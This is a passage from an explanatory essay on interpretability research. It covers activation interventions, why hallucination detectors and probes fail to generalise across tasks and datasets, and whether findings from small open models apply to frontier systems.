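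The 0.038 isn't directly comparable with the 68%, because the earlier test used a direction learned from the same task and changed eight layers. Exchanges at a single layer had a smaller effect on the colour questions too. Repeated exchanges might have more effect on states and countries, but Shih and colleagues haven't tried them. The wording clearly mattered, so the result doesn't mean that the model ignored authority.

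In part of the same experiment, the researchers added redundant sentences to the prompts without editing the activations. For example, they stated that each country was itself. This cut the effect of the authority wording from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states, but the signal in the activations kept about 90% of its strength. The information was still nearly as easy to read from the activations, but it influenced the answers much less.

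Directions also transferred poorly between tasks when the researchers used eight layers. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from the colour questions closed 9%. Authority values from the colour prompts closed 68% when the researchers inserted them along the direction learned for materials. The two tasks may therefore share some signal of high or low authority that the model represents differently in each. A direction that passes an intervention test on one task needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

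### Detectors that recognise the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a real case of the problem with tables described above. The RAGTruth dataset covers question answering, summaries and a data-to-text task, in which a model turns structured records into prose. With Llama 2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text answers contain a hallucination, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A detector can therefore score well on the whole dataset just by recognising the task.

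To show how well a detector could score using task type alone, the researchers wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. SAPLMA is an earlier detector that feeds activations to a small neural network. Sparse features come from a separate network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The last column gives results for each detector when trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

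| Detector | Data to text | Questions | Summaries | All RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Probe on sparse features | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

ReDeEP, which compares a model's use of the documents with its use of memory, barely beats the rule on the whole dataset and does worse than chance on the data-to-text answers. The low scores within each task suggest that much of its overall score comes from differences between the tasks. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON records, and a linear probe could identify that task from Llama's activations with an AUROC of 1.0. The same imbalance may have raised LUMINA's score for the same model on RAGTruth.

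Sparse features helped with questions but not with the other two tasks, and they gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations. Some researchers hope that such features will isolate meaningful concepts.

On SQuAD, every method performed close to chance. ReDeEP's settings also failed to transfer from RAGTruth to the Dolly dataset, where its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.62 using settings chosen for Dolly. Dubanowska and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when researchers negated the test sentences.

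These failures are serious, but they don't apply to every detector. RAGognizer did well on RAGTruth's questions without training on that dataset. Because that test covered only one task, RAGognizer can't have succeeded by recognising the data-to-text format. Dubanowska and colleagues accept that newer methods may transfer better. They recommend that anyone proposing a detector compare it with naive rules and linear probes, and test it on a dataset not used to train or tune it.

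### Recalling something is not the same as being right

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest another reason why probes for errors fail. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" alongside "Chicago" may use that association to write "Chicago" both in a sentence about where he studied, which is correct, and in one about where he was born, which is wrong.

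The researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual questions and divided the wrong answers into two groups. For each answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change indicated that the error came from an association with the subject, as in the Obama example. A small change indicated that the model was guessing without such an association, as when it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

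For Llama, probes distinguished correct answers from guesses not based on an association with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.69 for errors based on an association. The probability of the answer did not distinguish these errors from correct answers (AUROC 0.49), because the model assigned similar probabilities to both.

The difference in attention between the groups is expected, because the researchers defined the groups by blocking attention. However, changing the representations of the subject and of the last word also strongly affected both the correct answers and the associated errors. This supports the idea that similar processes produce both.

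No documents were involved, so the result concerns whether an answer is true, not whether a document supports it. It does suggest what a probe might detect when it checks an answer against a document. If activations reveal that a model is recalling something, a probe could plausibly use them to identify the source of an answer. But recall is only sometimes a fault. A model that recalls Room 4 may be adding a correct detail, an incorrect one or one that the memo also contains, and a signal of recall alone can't distinguish these cases.

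### Does a warning need to explain anything?

One defence of detectors is that people often want a warning and don't need an explanation. An editor who can check only ten of a hundred summaries benefits from any signal that ranks the faulty ones near the top, even if the model never uses what the signal measures.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who trust the sensible-looking highlights will make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg use this example to argue that better decisions are no evidence that an explanation is faithful, but it also shows that an unfaithful explanation can work well as a warning that the model is wrong.

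This defence is sound, but it doesn't cover a detector that fails on new data, because that detector has failed to predict errors. It also makes testing more important, since without knowing why a signal accompanies errors, nobody can tell in advance when it will stop doing so. A user would need labelled examples from their own documents, and new ones after changing the model, the prompt or the type of document.

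Researchers can test whether a model relies on an internal signal by intervening on it. This gives stronger evidence than a correlation, which critics of attention and probes are right to say doesn't establish reliance. The colour experiment shows that some signals pass this test, and a detector based on one of them would more plausibly measure what the model used. So far, that evidence covers how models respond to the stated authority of a claim in short prompts. ReDeEP's scores, or a probe's output on a long summary, would need their own interventions, with controls as strict as those that showed the second direction was unspecific.

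### From small open models to frontier systems

Cheang and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as Shih and colleagues did for their exchanges. Dubanowska and colleagues' main results come from models with 7 to 13 billion. The attention dispute mostly concerned far smaller networks that are now obsolete. Frontier systems are larger, have had more training and often write long reasoning before they answer.

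One clear case of a probe reading information that has little effect on the model's answer is enough to show that a probe's accuracy can't establish reliance, whatever the model's size. The measurements are much harder to extend to other models. The exchange closed 68% of the gap in one model and 30% in another of about the same size, so neither figure is a good estimate for a model many times larger.

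Some errors might be harder to detect in larger models. In Cheang and colleagues' tests with Llama, associated errors, the kind that probes miss, made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular ones. If a larger model has learned as much about most subjects as Llama has about the popular ones, more of its remaining errors may be of this kind. This is a guess based on one small model, and training could also change how larger models represent what they have learned.

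Long reasoning adds another difficulty, because the information may affect the answer through text the model writes first. Shih and colleagues changed activations only at the end of the prompt, just before a one-word answer. An experiment on a reasoning model would also have to trace the effect through the reasoning.

For most commercial systems, only the developer can run such tests. Outsiders can change "definitely" to "unverified rumor" in the input and compare the answers over many prompts. This measures how much the wording affects the answers, but it doesn't identify which internal signal carries the effect.
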